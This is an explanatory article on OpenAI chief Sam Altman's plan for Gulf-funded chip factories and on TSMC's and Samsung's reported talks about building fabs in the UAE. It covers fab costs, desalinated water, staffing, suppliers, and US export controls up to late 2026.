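# The UAE's talks with TSMC and Samsung on building chip factories in the Gulf

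## Sam Altman's plan for chip factories paid for by the Gulf, 2023–2025

From 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked investors in the United Arab Emirates to finance chip factories. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that executives of Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung had since visited the country to discuss building factories with Emirati state money. Their plans were much smaller than Altman's but could still have cost more than $100 billion. By December 2026 neither company had built a chip factory there. Most of what outsiders know about the two companies' talks comes from anonymous sources in a few newspapers, and much of it has not been confirmed on the record.

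A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make chips designed by other companies. TSMC is the largest foundry, and Samsung competes with it. Nvidia, the leading developer of AI chips, depends on TSMC to make them. Ludlow, Bass and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips*, noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design chips and have others make them, which costs far less than owning fabs. The best AI chips need the newest manufacturing processes, known as leading-edge, and only Intel, TSMC and Samsung led the field. Entering it is slow as well as expensive. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity for it and bringing it to high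 volume now takes five to seven years.

Estimates of the cost of one leading-edge fab range from about $23 billion to as much as $43 billion. The lower figure is based on Hutcheson's estimate, in *Sam Altman’s $7T play to save the semiconductor industry*, that $7 trillion was about 300 times the price of a single very large plant. The New York Times reporters Metz and Mickle gave the higher one, as an upper limit, in *Behind OpenAI’s Audacious Plan to Make AI Flow Like Electricity*. The figures may both be right, since fabs differ in size and in the generation of chip they make.

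A few institutions in Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital and main oil producer, held the Emirati money. Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, created GlobalFoundries in 2009 and is still the main owner of that US-based foundry, which does not make leading-edge chips. G42 is an AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is also the UAE's national security adviser. In March 2024 a state council that Tahnoon chairs founded MGX, an AI investment company, with Mubadala and G42 as partners and Tahnoon as chairman. Chip design and manufacturing was one of its three investment fields from the start, according to TRENDS MENA's *Abu Dhabi launches technology investment company MGX*. Tahnoon also chaired two other state funds that Altman courted, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and ADQ, according to Global Finance's *Altman Ups AI Arms Race*. Anyone who wanted Abu Dhabi to pay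 for fabs would probably have had to persuade him.

### The campaign, December 2023 to September 2024

In December 2023, people with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that Altman was talking with G42 about raising $8 billion to $10 billion for a chip venture. This first sum would have covered less than half of one fab, even at Hutcheson's price. A month later, Ludlow and colleagues reported that the money was for a global network of fabs, which Altman would set up with established chipmakers. The project was code-named Tigris, according to GZERO Media. Altman was also in talks with SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. He had been working on the venture before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, and he resumed when he returned. People familiar with his thinking said he expected AI to spread faster than the supply of chips. Since fabs take years to build, he thought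 the industry had to start at once to have enough chips near the end of the decade.

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported a far larger figure for the plan. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars To Reshape Business of Chips* reproduced the opening of a similar report, which said Altman was talking with investors, including the UAE government, about a project to expand the world's chipmaking capacity and its ability to power AI. Several people spoke of several trillion dollars, but only one of them gave the widely quoted range of $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, calculated that the upper figure was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023.

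According to the Journal's sources, Altman wanted to raise the money from Middle Eastern investors and have TSMC build and run the fabs. He had met Tahnoon, the SoftBank chief executive Masayoshi Son and TSMC officials, according to Nover's *Sam Altman's wish on a $7 trillion star*. He had also met the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose government's support he needed. It is less clear where the fabs would be built. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's story, Altman preferred the United States. Seven months later, Metz and Mickle described a plan for fabs and data centers across the globe, including in the Middle East.

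MGX entered the talks in March, the month it was founded. *OpenAI’s CEO Receives Hope From The Middle East* (Zuhair) relayed a Financial Times report that MGX was discussing a funding deal with OpenAI. MGX hoped to have $100 billion under management within a few years, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s new AI investment firm MGX in talks with Altman*. That was a large sum for an AI investor, and it would have paid for two fabs at the Times's upper price.

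The fullest account came in September 2024, when Metz and Mickle drew on nine people close to OpenAI's discussions. In the original plan, as they described it, the UAE would pay to build several fabs. The plant and its machines account for much of the cost of a leading-edge chip, so a foundry that did not have to buy them could make chips more cheaply. TSMC could then make more chips for Nvidia, and OpenAI and other companies would put those chips into new data centers, some of them in the UAE. OpenAI would gain computing power without owning a fab, which it could hardly have afforded with sales of a little over $3 billion a year and spending of about $7 billion. It is less clear what the UAE would have received in return. Metz and Mickle found it hazy who would pay, who would get the money and even what would be built.

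### What $7 trillion would have bought

*TSMC execs allegedly dismissed Sam Altman as ‘podcasting bro’*, a thread by soAsian on a chip industry forum, contains a longer copy of the Times article. According to this copy, Altman visited TSMC's headquarters soon after he began raising money. Two people briefed on the conversation said he told TSMC's executives that his vision of 36 fabs and additional data centers would take $7 trillion and many years.

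At the highest estimate of $43 billion each, 36 fabs would cost about $1.55 trillion, or 22 percent of the total. At $23 billion each, they would cost about $830 billion, or 12 percent. Most of the money must therefore have been for something else. The two people named data centers, and electricity was probably included too. Fortune (2024), citing the Journal, reported that power suppliers were to join OpenAI, investors and chipmakers in the project. Altman wrote on X that the world needed more "fab capacity, energy, data centers, etc." than people were planning to build.

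At the prices OpenAI later gave, data centers could quickly use up the remainder. In September 2024 Altman presented a study at the White House that proposed data centers that would each cost $100 billion, hold two million AI chips and use 5 gigawatts of power. The $5.45 trillion left over after 36 fabs at the higher price would pay for 54 of these data centers. This calculation is an illustration, not OpenAI's budget, but it makes the total seem less strange than it did that February, when some critics assumed all of it was for fabs. Alexis Serfaty of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who called the sum "preposterously high", told Nover that it would buy 300 fabs.

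Altman has denied the $7 trillion figure. At an Intel event in February 2024, he said that nobody yet knew the cost and that the number came from an anonymously sourced report. He said it was always possible to "find some anonymous source to say something", according to Fierce Sensors' *OpenAI CEO Altman again invokes need for oversight of AI*. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company had never considered multitrillion-dollar projects and was exploring something on the scale of hundreds of billions. She allowed that total worldwide spending on AI infrastructure could reach trillions over several decades. The two versions may be closer than they sound, since Altman could have told TSMC that the world would need $7 trillion of infrastructure and a listener could have taken that for the sum he was trying to raise. No public recording or document would settle the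 question.

### Whether the world needed more fabs than the foundries would build

The best argument for the plan is that a foundry risks more by building too many fabs than by building too few. Overbuilding leaves it with idle plants that cost tens of billions of dollars, while a shortage keeps its fabs full and its prices good, and hurts its customers most. OpenAI therefore had reason to want more fabs than TSMC would choose to build, and an outside investor willing to bear the cost could in principle pay for the extra ones. The UAE had state funds looking for AI investments and more electricity than it needed, at a time when American companies were struggling to find enough for new data centers. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, told the Times in March 2024 that there was a business case for so large a deal.

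TSMC's executives found the idea absurd and began calling Altman a "podcasting bro", according to a single person briefed on the meeting who spoke to the Times. They considered even a few additional fabs very risky, let alone 36, because of the money involved. Wei also criticized Altman publicly at TSMC's annual shareholders' meeting in 2024, saying, "Sam Altman, he's too aggressive, too aggressive for me to believe," according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC execs allegedly dismissed Sam Altman as ‘podcasting bro’*.

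Emirati money would have moved only some of this risk off TSMC's books. If demand had fallen short, dozens of new fabs would have lowered the price of chips from TSMC's existing fabs, whoever had paid for the new ones. Serfaty also objected that few people know how to run an advanced fab, and more capital does not quickly increase their number.

The disagreement is partly about how far to trust customers' forecasts. On the July 2026 call, Wei said he believes that each customer gives him an honest number, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." Chief executives are paid to be aggressive, and several of them may be counting on the same sales. So TSMC reduces the total and checks the progress of its customers' data centers, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure that its chips will not end up in storage. On this view, Altman's figure of 36 fabs was a larger version of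 the usual aggressive forecast.

The evidence from 2026 favors Altman on the shortage. In January TSMC's management said that the main bottleneck for AI was its own supply of wafers, not electricity, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In June Wei told reporters that demand "has outstripped what we can supply", according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. As a foundry's chief, Wei has some interest in talking up demand, but Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, also found Nvidia and other AI chipmakers still short of both advanced chips and advanced packaging, the step that joins several chips into one processor. In October Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests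 while TSMC expanded, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Wei said in the spring of 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build, according to t.media. Fabs begun in early 2024, when Altman was promoting his plan, would have opened in 2026 and early 2027, in the middle of the shortage, so the view that even a few more were too dangerous now looks mistaken.

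Altman's figure of 36 plants may still have been wrong, and the plants may not have needed Gulf money. By October 2026 TSMC was planning 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad, about half of Altman's number, and was paying for them itself. In July it had raised its capital budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and it held $110 billion in cash and securities, so cheap capital was the part of Altman's offer it needed least. TSMC also remained cautious. In October it raised its forecast of sales growth for the year to 44 percent but left the capital budget unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported.

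TSMC has since shown some interest in fabs that another company plans to build. Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have started a project, Terafab, to build a chip plant that makes a million wafers a month. In June 2026 Wei wished Musk "good luck" with it and said it would take a long time, according to KrASIA. By October the two sides were negotiating. Asked whether TSMC would own and operate the fabs, Wei said that various arrangements were possible but that TSMC had to run them, according to 张's *台积电法说会*. Having TSMC run a factory owned by an outsider is close to what Altman proposed in 2024, so separating a fab's owner from its operator was perhaps not what made his plan seem absurd.

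### A smaller plan and a different request

By September 2024 Altman had scaled his plan back to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI would first help build data centers in the United States to win the government's support, largely because American officials feared that technology in the UAE might reach China, and a US company needed export licenses to build there. At the White House Altman presented the new data centers as a way to re-industrialize America and create as many as 500,000 jobs. He also warned officials there that if the United States did not work with the UAE, China would. Talks with the UAE, the chipmakers and the US Department of Commerce continued. OpenAI also looked elsewhere for power. In Tokyo a Japanese official laughed on hearing that the company wanted 5 gigawatts, and in Germany OpenAI discussed a data center that would run on North Sea wind.

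A year later, Altman returned to East Asia with a simpler request. From late September 2025, he met TSMC, Samsung, the memory maker SK Hynix and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, and pressed them to expand capacity and prioritize OpenAI's orders. Kumar reported this for Reuters in *OpenAI's Altman seeks funds for infrastructure expansion on Asia, Middle East tour*, citing the Wall Street Journal and noting that Reuters could not immediately verify it. The Journal's sources said Altman also planned to meet investors in the UAE, but he wanted their money for OpenAI's own infrastructure and research. The company expected to spend about $16 billion on rented servers in 2025 and perhaps $400 billion in 2029.

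The Korean part of the tour led to a public announcement. On October 1, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung and SK, the parent group of SK Hynix, were joining Stargate, its program for building AI infrastructure. The two companies planned to increase their output of advanced memory chips, with a target of 900,000 wafers a month entering production. The letters of intent covered memory, which AI processors need in large amounts, and did not commit Samsung's foundry business to a new fab in the Gulf or anywhere else.

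Altman got no comparable announcement from TSMC. When the newsletter Stratechery asked him that month about adding a second supplier, he replied, "I would like TSMC to just build more capacity," as quoted in Fudzilla's *Don't trust Intel yet* (2025). He no longer proposed that Abu Dhabi pay for that capacity. By March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026), he had again been talking for months about spending trillions, this time on data centers.

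## The September 2024 talks with TSMC and Samsung

On September 22, 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC and Samsung had each sent senior people to the UAE, on separate visits, to discuss building chip factories there. TSMC's executives talked about a complex on par with its largest and most advanced sites in Taiwan. Samsung was considering major new operations in the country in the coming years. According to The Japan Times, the Journal relied on different anonymous sources for each company, citing people familiar with the interactions for TSMC and other people who knew Samsung's strategy for Samsung.

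### The proposed terms and the replies

Under the initial terms, the UAE would fund the projects and Mubadala would play a central role, according to *TSMC, Samsung consider building chip factories in UAE, WSJ reports*, by Dey and Mishra for Reuters. *TSMC and Samsung in talks with UAE to build chip megafactories*, a CNBC summary carried by NBC Miami, said the projects would be "largely funded" by the UAE, which would leave room for some contribution from the chipmakers.

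The total could exceed $100 billion, but accounts differ on what that figure covers. The Decoder's *TSMC and Samsung consider building $100B chip factories in UAE* applied it to TSMC's complex alone. Jo's (2024) *Middle East’s big AI push lures South Korean tech firms* and Park's *Report on potential Samsung chip plant in UAE met with industry skepticism*, both Korean newspaper articles, gave it as the total for the projects, which seems the safer reading. Taiwan News put the price of a state-of-the-art plant at up to $20 billion, so $100 billion would pay for about five.

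The stated aim was to raise global chip production and lower prices without hurting the chipmakers' profits. That would work only if someone else gave up money, and here the UAE would have done so by accepting a low return on its fabs. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Mubadala would have owned the plants, leased them to the foundries or taken a share of their profits, which makes the offer hard to judge.

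The parties confirmed very little publicly. TSMC said that it was "always open to constructive discussion" on developing the industry, but that it was focused on its existing expansion projects and had no new investment plans to disclose. It declined to comment when an Emirati newspaper asked about the Journal's story, according to *TSMC and Samsung interest in UAE could boost chip supply chain* (Cabral, 2024). Samsung declined to comment to Reuters and did not answer the Emirati paper. A Mubadala spokesperson told the Journal that MGX had made semiconductors a strategic focus and was "in regular dialogue with partners around the world", but that there were no detailed plans for such a project in the UAE. The US National Security Council made only a general statement that its technology partnership with the UAE was "moving in the right direction".

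Nobody has publicly named an executive who made the trip, a site, a process generation or a date for starting work. Some retellings went further than the evidence. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Seeking Breakthrough in Foundry, Plans Semiconductor Factory Establishment in UAE* said that the two chief executives had visited in person and that the plan would soon take shape, whereas the Journal had mentioned only senior figures and warned that the projects might never happen. Ray Yang, a director at Taiwan's government-sponsored Industrial Technology Research Institute, suspected that the story had grown out of a visit by TSMC's marketing staff. He said that an investment in the UAE "has not even begun to take shape", according to The Exchange Asia's *TSMC obtains approval for US$7.5bn investment*. Yang was guessing, and TSMC could easily have denied the visit but did not. Some meeting probably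 took place, but how senior the participants were remains uncertain.

### What each company stood to gain

Samsung had the clearer motive. It was the world's second-largest foundry in the second quarter of 2024, but it held only 11.5 percent of the market, compared with TSMC's 62.3 percent. Samsung has to develop each new process much as TSMC does and recover the cost from far fewer orders, so outside capital is worth more to it. Asia Business Daily also pointed to the ties between Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, and the UAE's rulers. Lee's first foreign business trip as chairman, in 2022, was to the construction site of the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant. In February 2024 he flew to the UAE a day after a Korean court acquitted him in a fraud case, and in May he discussed investment with the country's president in Seoul.

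Samsung's foundry business was short of customers, and a fab in the Gulf would not have brought it more. Park found Korean analysts and industry sources very skeptical of the project. Samsung had suspended one factory at Pyeongtaek in South Korea and was considering using another, which had been planned to include some foundry lines, only for memory chips. It had also delayed the opening of its new foundry plant in Taylor, Texas, from late 2024 to 2026, according to TrendForce, and Korean media blamed a lack of orders. Perhaps Emirati companies could have promised to buy the output of a local plant, but the reported terms included no such promise. Samsung's position then got worse, and in 2025 it had 7.2 percent of the foundry market, compared with TSMC's 69.9 percent, according to Herald Business.

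TSMC had more customers than it could serve and enough cash to build for them, so a Gulf complex would have helped it mainly by putting some capacity outside Taiwan. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that over 90 percent of the company's capacity is on the island, where a war or blockade would stop most of the world's production of advanced chips. But several other governments also wanted a TSMC fab for similar reasons, and the United States, Japan and Germany already had projects under way.

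TSMC also needed its own government's consent. Taiwanese companies must apply for approval to invest more than NT$1.5 billion (about $46 million) abroad, and the economics ministry can refuse on grounds of national security or economic development, Taiwan News reported. Joint ventures abroad also need permission, according to Daily Sabah's *Taiwan says TSMC needs approval for overseas chip ventures*. Taiwan had also limited how advanced TSMC's overseas chips could be. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the economics minister, J.W. Kuo, dismissed those limits as "old-time rules" in January 2025. It is not clear that TSMC could have counted on this view in September 2024, when it was reportedly discussing a Gulf copy of its best sites.

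### Water and dust

The US government's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (NIST, 2024) lists TSMC's criteria for choosing its Phoenix site: an existing chip industry nearby, enough land, reliable power, little risk of natural disaster, adequate water and good transport. The UAE does well on land, power and transport. Most of the doubts in 2024 were about water and the lack of a local chip industry with its engineers and suppliers.

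Water is the obstacle that commentators raised most often. A fab rinses its wafers repeatedly as it builds up the layers of a chip, and the circuits are so fine that a stray particle or a trace of dried salt can ruin them. Tap water would leave both behind, so fabs use ultrapure water, which has had almost all particles, salts and organic matter removed. Intel's sustainability director, Fawn Bergen, told Communications of the ACM that water is "almost as critical as silicon" to chipmaking. Water is one of the first things Intel asks about when it considers a new site.

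The UAE gets most of its water by desalinating seawater. In reverse osmosis, the usual modern method, pumps force seawater through a membrane with pores so small that most of the salt stays behind. The resulting water is good enough to drink but not to rinse wafers. Every fab has to purify its supply, so the extra step in the Gulf is desalination, though several accounts of the Journal's story treated the further purification as a special burden. In Phoenix, for example, TSMC has had to adapt its recycling system to unusually high levels of calcium and magnesium in the local water, according to Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* (2025).

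The Phoenix figures give an idea of what that would cost. At full production, NIST expected TSMC's first fab there to draw 4.75 million gallons of city water a day, or about 18,000 cubic metres, and to use 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Reverse osmosis typically takes 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of seawater turned into fresh water. At the higher figure:

18,000 m³ × 4 kWh = 72,000 kWh, or 0.072 GWh a day

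0.072 ÷ 2.85 = 2.5 percent of the fab's electricity

Even if desalination took 10 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, the share would be about 6 percent. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for desalination in the main example would cost $2.6 million a year, while the chip factory would cost around $20 billion to build. The desalination plant would add to the cost, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of the factory.

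This probably overestimates the energy, since fabs reuse water. Axios reported that the first fab recycled 65 percent of its 4.75 million gallons a day, so it would need less than 1.7 million gallons of fresh water daily. A reclamation plant due in 2028 should raise the recycling rate to 85 percent at first and later to 90 percent or more.

A complex like the one TSMC reportedly discussed would need much more water. One large new TSMC plant in Taiwan is expected to use 100,000 cubic metres a day, according to Wccftech's *TSMC’s Second 2nm Plant Sparks Environmental Concerns For Water & Power Usage*. Desalinating that much would require about 17 megawatts of continuous power, which is small compared with the needs of the giant data centers the UAE was offering to run.

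Water is a modest cost. The harder requirement is an uninterrupted supply, because fabs run around the clock. Unlike Taiwan's reservoirs, desalination does not depend on rain, but it does depend on a few coastal plants that an enemy could hit. The danger is real. MEED has since reported that the petrochemicals producer Borouge had to restore its complex at Ruwais, in Abu Dhabi, after Iranian attacks.

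A Korean industry official also told Jo that the sandy Gulf was unsuitable for making the most intricate chips. But TSMC makes advanced chips in the desert in Phoenix, in cleanrooms with filtered air, and US regulators class the surrounding county as having a serious problem with coarse airborne particles. Dust would make filtering the air more expensive, but it is a weak reason to rule out the UAE.

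### Engineers

NIST estimated that TSMC's three fabs in Phoenix, then a $65 billion investment, would employ 3,250 people. TSMC has since raised its planned investment at the site to $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and expects over 18,000 on-site employees, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). That is 50 people per billion dollars under the earlier plan and about 68 under the later one. At those rates, a $100 billion complex in the UAE might have needed about 5,000 to 7,000 people, including engineers, technicians and support staff.

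That is not many workers for a country whose workforce is already mostly foreign, but few people anywhere have the right experience. Michael Bruck, a chip design expert in Dubai, said that the Gulf lacked manufacturing engineers and that its universities would need advanced degrees in fields such as electronic engineering, materials science, solid state physics and chemistry (Bhat, 2024, *Water shortage and talent hole hinder Gulf chips ambition*). Engineers also need experience in a working fab, because much of the skill lies in finding out why a particular machine has begun to spoil wafers, and they learn that on the job. The first staff would therefore have had to come from Taiwan and South Korea.

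TSMC has itself struggled to move such knowledge abroad. In 1996 it founded WaferTech, a fab in Washington state, with three of its customers. Patel and colleagues recount that nearly every cost exceeded the estimates and that the managers in America and at headquarters worked badly together. Operations took four years to return to normal, and even then the profit margin on identical products was 20 to 25 percent lower than in Taiwan. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, later said that a dream fulfilled had become "a nightmare fulfilled" as the company ran into problems with costs, people and culture.

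TSMC's Arizona project has gone better. The company began building the first fab in April 2021 and started production in late 2024. The head of its Arizona business said in October 2024 that the early yield, the share of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues caution that TSMC had been running the same process in Taiwan for more than two years, so it had already solved most of the problems, and that many of the first Arizona chips were small, which made them easier to produce without defects. Still, the result is good evidence that TSMC can now reproduce its methods abroad. The second fab, begun in February 2022, should reach volume production in the second half of 2027.

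TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, opened in 2024 and makes older kinds of chips, largely for Sony, so it is little evidence of whether TSMC could staff a leading-edge complex in a country with no chip industry.

TSMC would also have had to choose which sites to staff. About 87 percent of its 83,000 employees work in Taiwan, and the 5,000 to 7,000 people needed in the UAE would equal 7 to 10 percent of its workforce there. Not all of them would have had to come from Taiwan, but Patel and colleagues argue that the supply of Taiwanese engineers available to start a foreign fab is limited and that a UAE project might have set back the one in Arizona. Competition for these engineers has since grown. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, 2026, and has filed plans for a $22.6 billion site in Texas that would start production in 2031, according to Downing (2026), in *TSMC’s $22.6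 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*.

### Suppliers

A fab depends on a constant supply of gases, chemicals and spare parts, and on technicians who can repair its machines at any hour. A broken machine can hold up wafers worth far more than the part it needs, so suppliers and foundries both benefit from being close together. Cliff Hou, one of TSMC's operating chiefs, has described the company's model as a "one-hour semiconductor ecosystem", in which it can get anything it needs within an hour. Taiwan's main science park, at Hsinchu, has at least 189 chip companies.

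TSMC's method of building abroad makes it more dependent on its existing suppliers. It copies a fab in Taiwan as closely as it can, and NIST notes that this includes using the same equipment models and material suppliers, because the technical specifications are so tight. Acid or gas from a different supplier may contain different impurities, so engineers would have to test it before using it on wafers. The Taiwanese suppliers must therefore ship their products a long way or open plants near the new fab, and they will open plants only if they expect enough business there.

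Five years after TSMC chose Arizona, most of its raw-material suppliers had still not set up in the state, according to Patel and colleagues. They also report that a failure at Linde, the local gas supplier, sent impure gas into the fab and forced TSMC to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars. In Taiwan, TSMC runs its own gas systems. If the supply chain is this thin in the United States, which has made chips for decades, it would have been thinner in the UAE.

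*What will it take for the UAE to become a semiconductor manufacturing* quotes Bob Johnson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying that a new chipmaking country has to win over hundreds of supporting companies as well as a foundry. He called this "a high hurdle that nobody so far has been able to overcome" and cited India, where companies repeatedly announced fabs and then dropped them. His claim may be too strong, since Intel has made chips in Israel for decades, but Intel's first fab there started production in 1985, 11 years after the company began with a design center. Estimates for the UAE ranged from five to seven years under good conditions to more than a decade. Bruck advised starting with assembly and testing, which follow fabrication and are less demanding.

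### What the UAE could offer in return

Money was the UAE's most obvious attraction. Mubadala managed $302 billion in 2024 and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority about $1 trillion, according to Jo. Paying for a $100 billion project alone would have taken a third of Mubadala's portfolio, so the UAE would probably have spread the cost over many years or several funds. Hutcheson argued in *TSMC's Arabian Flights* that the huge cost of chipmaking appeals to a state preparing for the end of oil because it keeps competitors out. But MEED's *TSMC and Samsung in early UAE talks* (2024), drawing on the Journal, noted that fabs go out of date quickly. The UAE would have had to keep buying new machines to stop its complex from falling behind. Mubadala had already dropped an earlier plan for a fab in Abu Dhabi.

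Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, listed energy, logistics and quick decisions by regulators as the UAE's other strengths. Quick decisions could matter a good deal, since getting permits for a fab takes about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan. Cheap, plentiful power is a much better reason to build data centers in the Gulf than to build fabs there. At the Phoenix rate, five fabs would use about 0.6 gigawatts, while each of the data centers that Altman was proposing that month would use 5 gigawatts.

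The remaining question was whether Washington would allow such chips to be made in a country that trades heavily with China. Neither company could settle that, though both had already talked to American officials about it. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and TSMC Discuss Semiconductor Factory Construction in UAE* quotes the Journal as reporting that the chipmakers did not expect Washington's concerns to go away soon and that construction was unlikely to start until they did.

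## Washington's conditions and the revived talks of 2025

The US government had a say in these plans because nobody can run a leading-edge fab without American technology. Applied Materials and KLA, two of the main makers of chipmaking machines, are US companies and need a government license to send certain machines and know-how abroad. Buying from ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan does not fully avoid US control. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can restrict exports of some foreign-made goods if American software or technology went into making them, as Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Presses BIS About Possible Use of FDP Rule* (2024) explains. In December 2024, the Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS, created new rules of this kind for chipmaking equipment (BIS, 2024). It aimed them chiefly at China, but the United States could use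 the same method against any country.

A fab needs spare parts and chemicals for as long as it runs, so permission to build one in the Gulf would not have been enough. TSMC has faced this problem at its plant in Nanjing. The United States restricts shipments of chipmaking gear to all plants in China, including foreign-owned ones. Under Biden, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix obtained indefinite waivers, which let suppliers ship to their Chinese plants without a separate license each time. *U.S. pulls TSMC's waiver for China shipments of chip supplies* (Hawkins and Lee, 2025) reported in September 2025 that American officials had told TSMC its waiver would end on December 31. Samsung and SK Hynix lost theirs too, and officials expected the change to require 1,000 more permits a year.

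Before the deadline, the Commerce Department gave the Nanjing plant a one-year license covering all its suppliers (Jin and Lee, 2025, *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China*). TSMC said the license would keep the plant running without interruption, but it replaced an indefinite permission. TSMC could bear the uncertainty because Nanjing has only about 3 percent of its capacity and makes a type of chip first sold more than a decade ago. The UAE does not face the same restrictions as China, but anyone investing more than $100 billion in fabs there would have to trust several future American administrations to keep the supplies coming.

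### The rules in late 2026

In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members get the most generous exceptions from export licensing. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), cautioned that the change widened the exceptions but did not abolish licensing, contrary to some press coverage.

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) limits the main new exception to the UAE's government agencies and eight American technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. These approved organizations can also receive advanced AI chips without a license. So can G42 and its affiliate Core42, though their approval expires in April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. TSMC and Samsung are not approved, and neither is Mubadala, because the approval of government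 agencies does not extend to state-owned companies. BIS said it intends to look favorably on applications involving MGX, but it mentioned only semiconductors and servers, which data centers need.

The new exception covers some items used in chip packaging, so the rules now favor the kind of modest start that Bruck recommended. A foundry could also apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary would have 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. A fab would therefore still depend on a political decision.

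The license requirement for AI chips also applies to transfers within the UAE, so a fab in Abu Dhabi would probably have needed a license to supply a data center in the same city, unless the data center's operator was on the list. Foundries must also presume that an advanced design from a company the United States has not vetted is for a restricted AI chip, and since November 19, 2026, a new rule has given them fewer ways to show otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

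### What the Biden administration wanted

When TSMC and Samsung spoke to American officials in 2024, the Biden administration already feared that AI chips sold to the Gulf would reach China. It had restricted shipments to more than 40 countries and slowed its approval of large orders, the Taipei Times reported. Officials discussed a ceiling on what each country could buy. Some also saw licenses as leverage, since a company that wanted Nvidia's chips might agree to cut its ties to China. G42 had agreed to divest from the Chinese company Huawei to clear the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft, according to Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025).

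TSMC and Samsung discussed giving the United States oversight of what their Emirati plants made and where they shipped it, according to The Decoder's summary of the Wall Street Journal's story. This would have addressed the fear of diversion fairly directly, since inspectors could have compared the wafers entering a plant with the chips leaving it.

American officials may have asked for much more. Notebookcheck's *TSMC eyes UAE for multibillion-dollar chip gigafab*, citing Bloomberg, reports that they wanted control of a share of the output in emergencies and de facto sovereignty over the site, and that Abu Dhabi found these terms unacceptable. The claim does not appear in the Taipei Times' reprint of Bloomberg's story, *TSMC evaluates advanced fab in UAE* (2025). Newspapers often shorten the stories they reprint, so this does not refute the claim, but it is second-hand and deserves less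 confidence than the rest of Bloomberg's account.

A refusal would be understandable. The most likely emergency was a war over Taiwan, when advanced chips would be scarcest, so the UAE would have paid for most of the complex and then lost part of its output when it was most valuable. The demand for control of the site had a small precedent. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* mentions that American customs officers already inspect travelers and enforce US law at a facility in Abu Dhabi. But allowing that is a much smaller concession than giving up control of the most expensive factory in the country.

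### The talks of 2025

The talks had died down by the end of Biden's term but resumed under Trump, who visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025 and agreed on an AI partnership with the UAE. On May 30, Bloomberg reported that TSMC was considering an advanced plant in the country. Its unnamed sources said the company had met several times in the preceding months with MGX officials and with Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy to the Middle East.

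They were discussing a gigafab, a complex of six fabs similar to the one TSMC was building in Arizona. Bloomberg gave no price, but at $23 billion to $43 billion per fab, six would cost $138 billion to $258 billion. At the time, TSMC planned to spend $165 billion in Arizona, but that sum also covered packaging plants and research. The sources expected construction in the UAE to be at least several years away, so the parties were probably still exploring the idea.

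A TSMC spokeswoman said the company did not comment on market rumors and was concentrating on its current expansion. The White House, Witkoff's office, MGX and the Emirati foreign ministry did not respond. TSMC has never announced such a project, but some trade publications made it sound settled. For example, All About Industries ran an article titled *TSMC has Plans for a Gigafab in the United Arab Emirates*, although the article noted that neither the company nor the two governments had confirmed the story.

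### The objections in Washington

Some senior Trump officials doubted or opposed the idea. They feared it would take money and managers away from Arizona, the centerpiece of an American effort to bring chipmaking home. The concern about money was fairly weak if Abu Dhabi was going to pay, as it had offered to in 2024.

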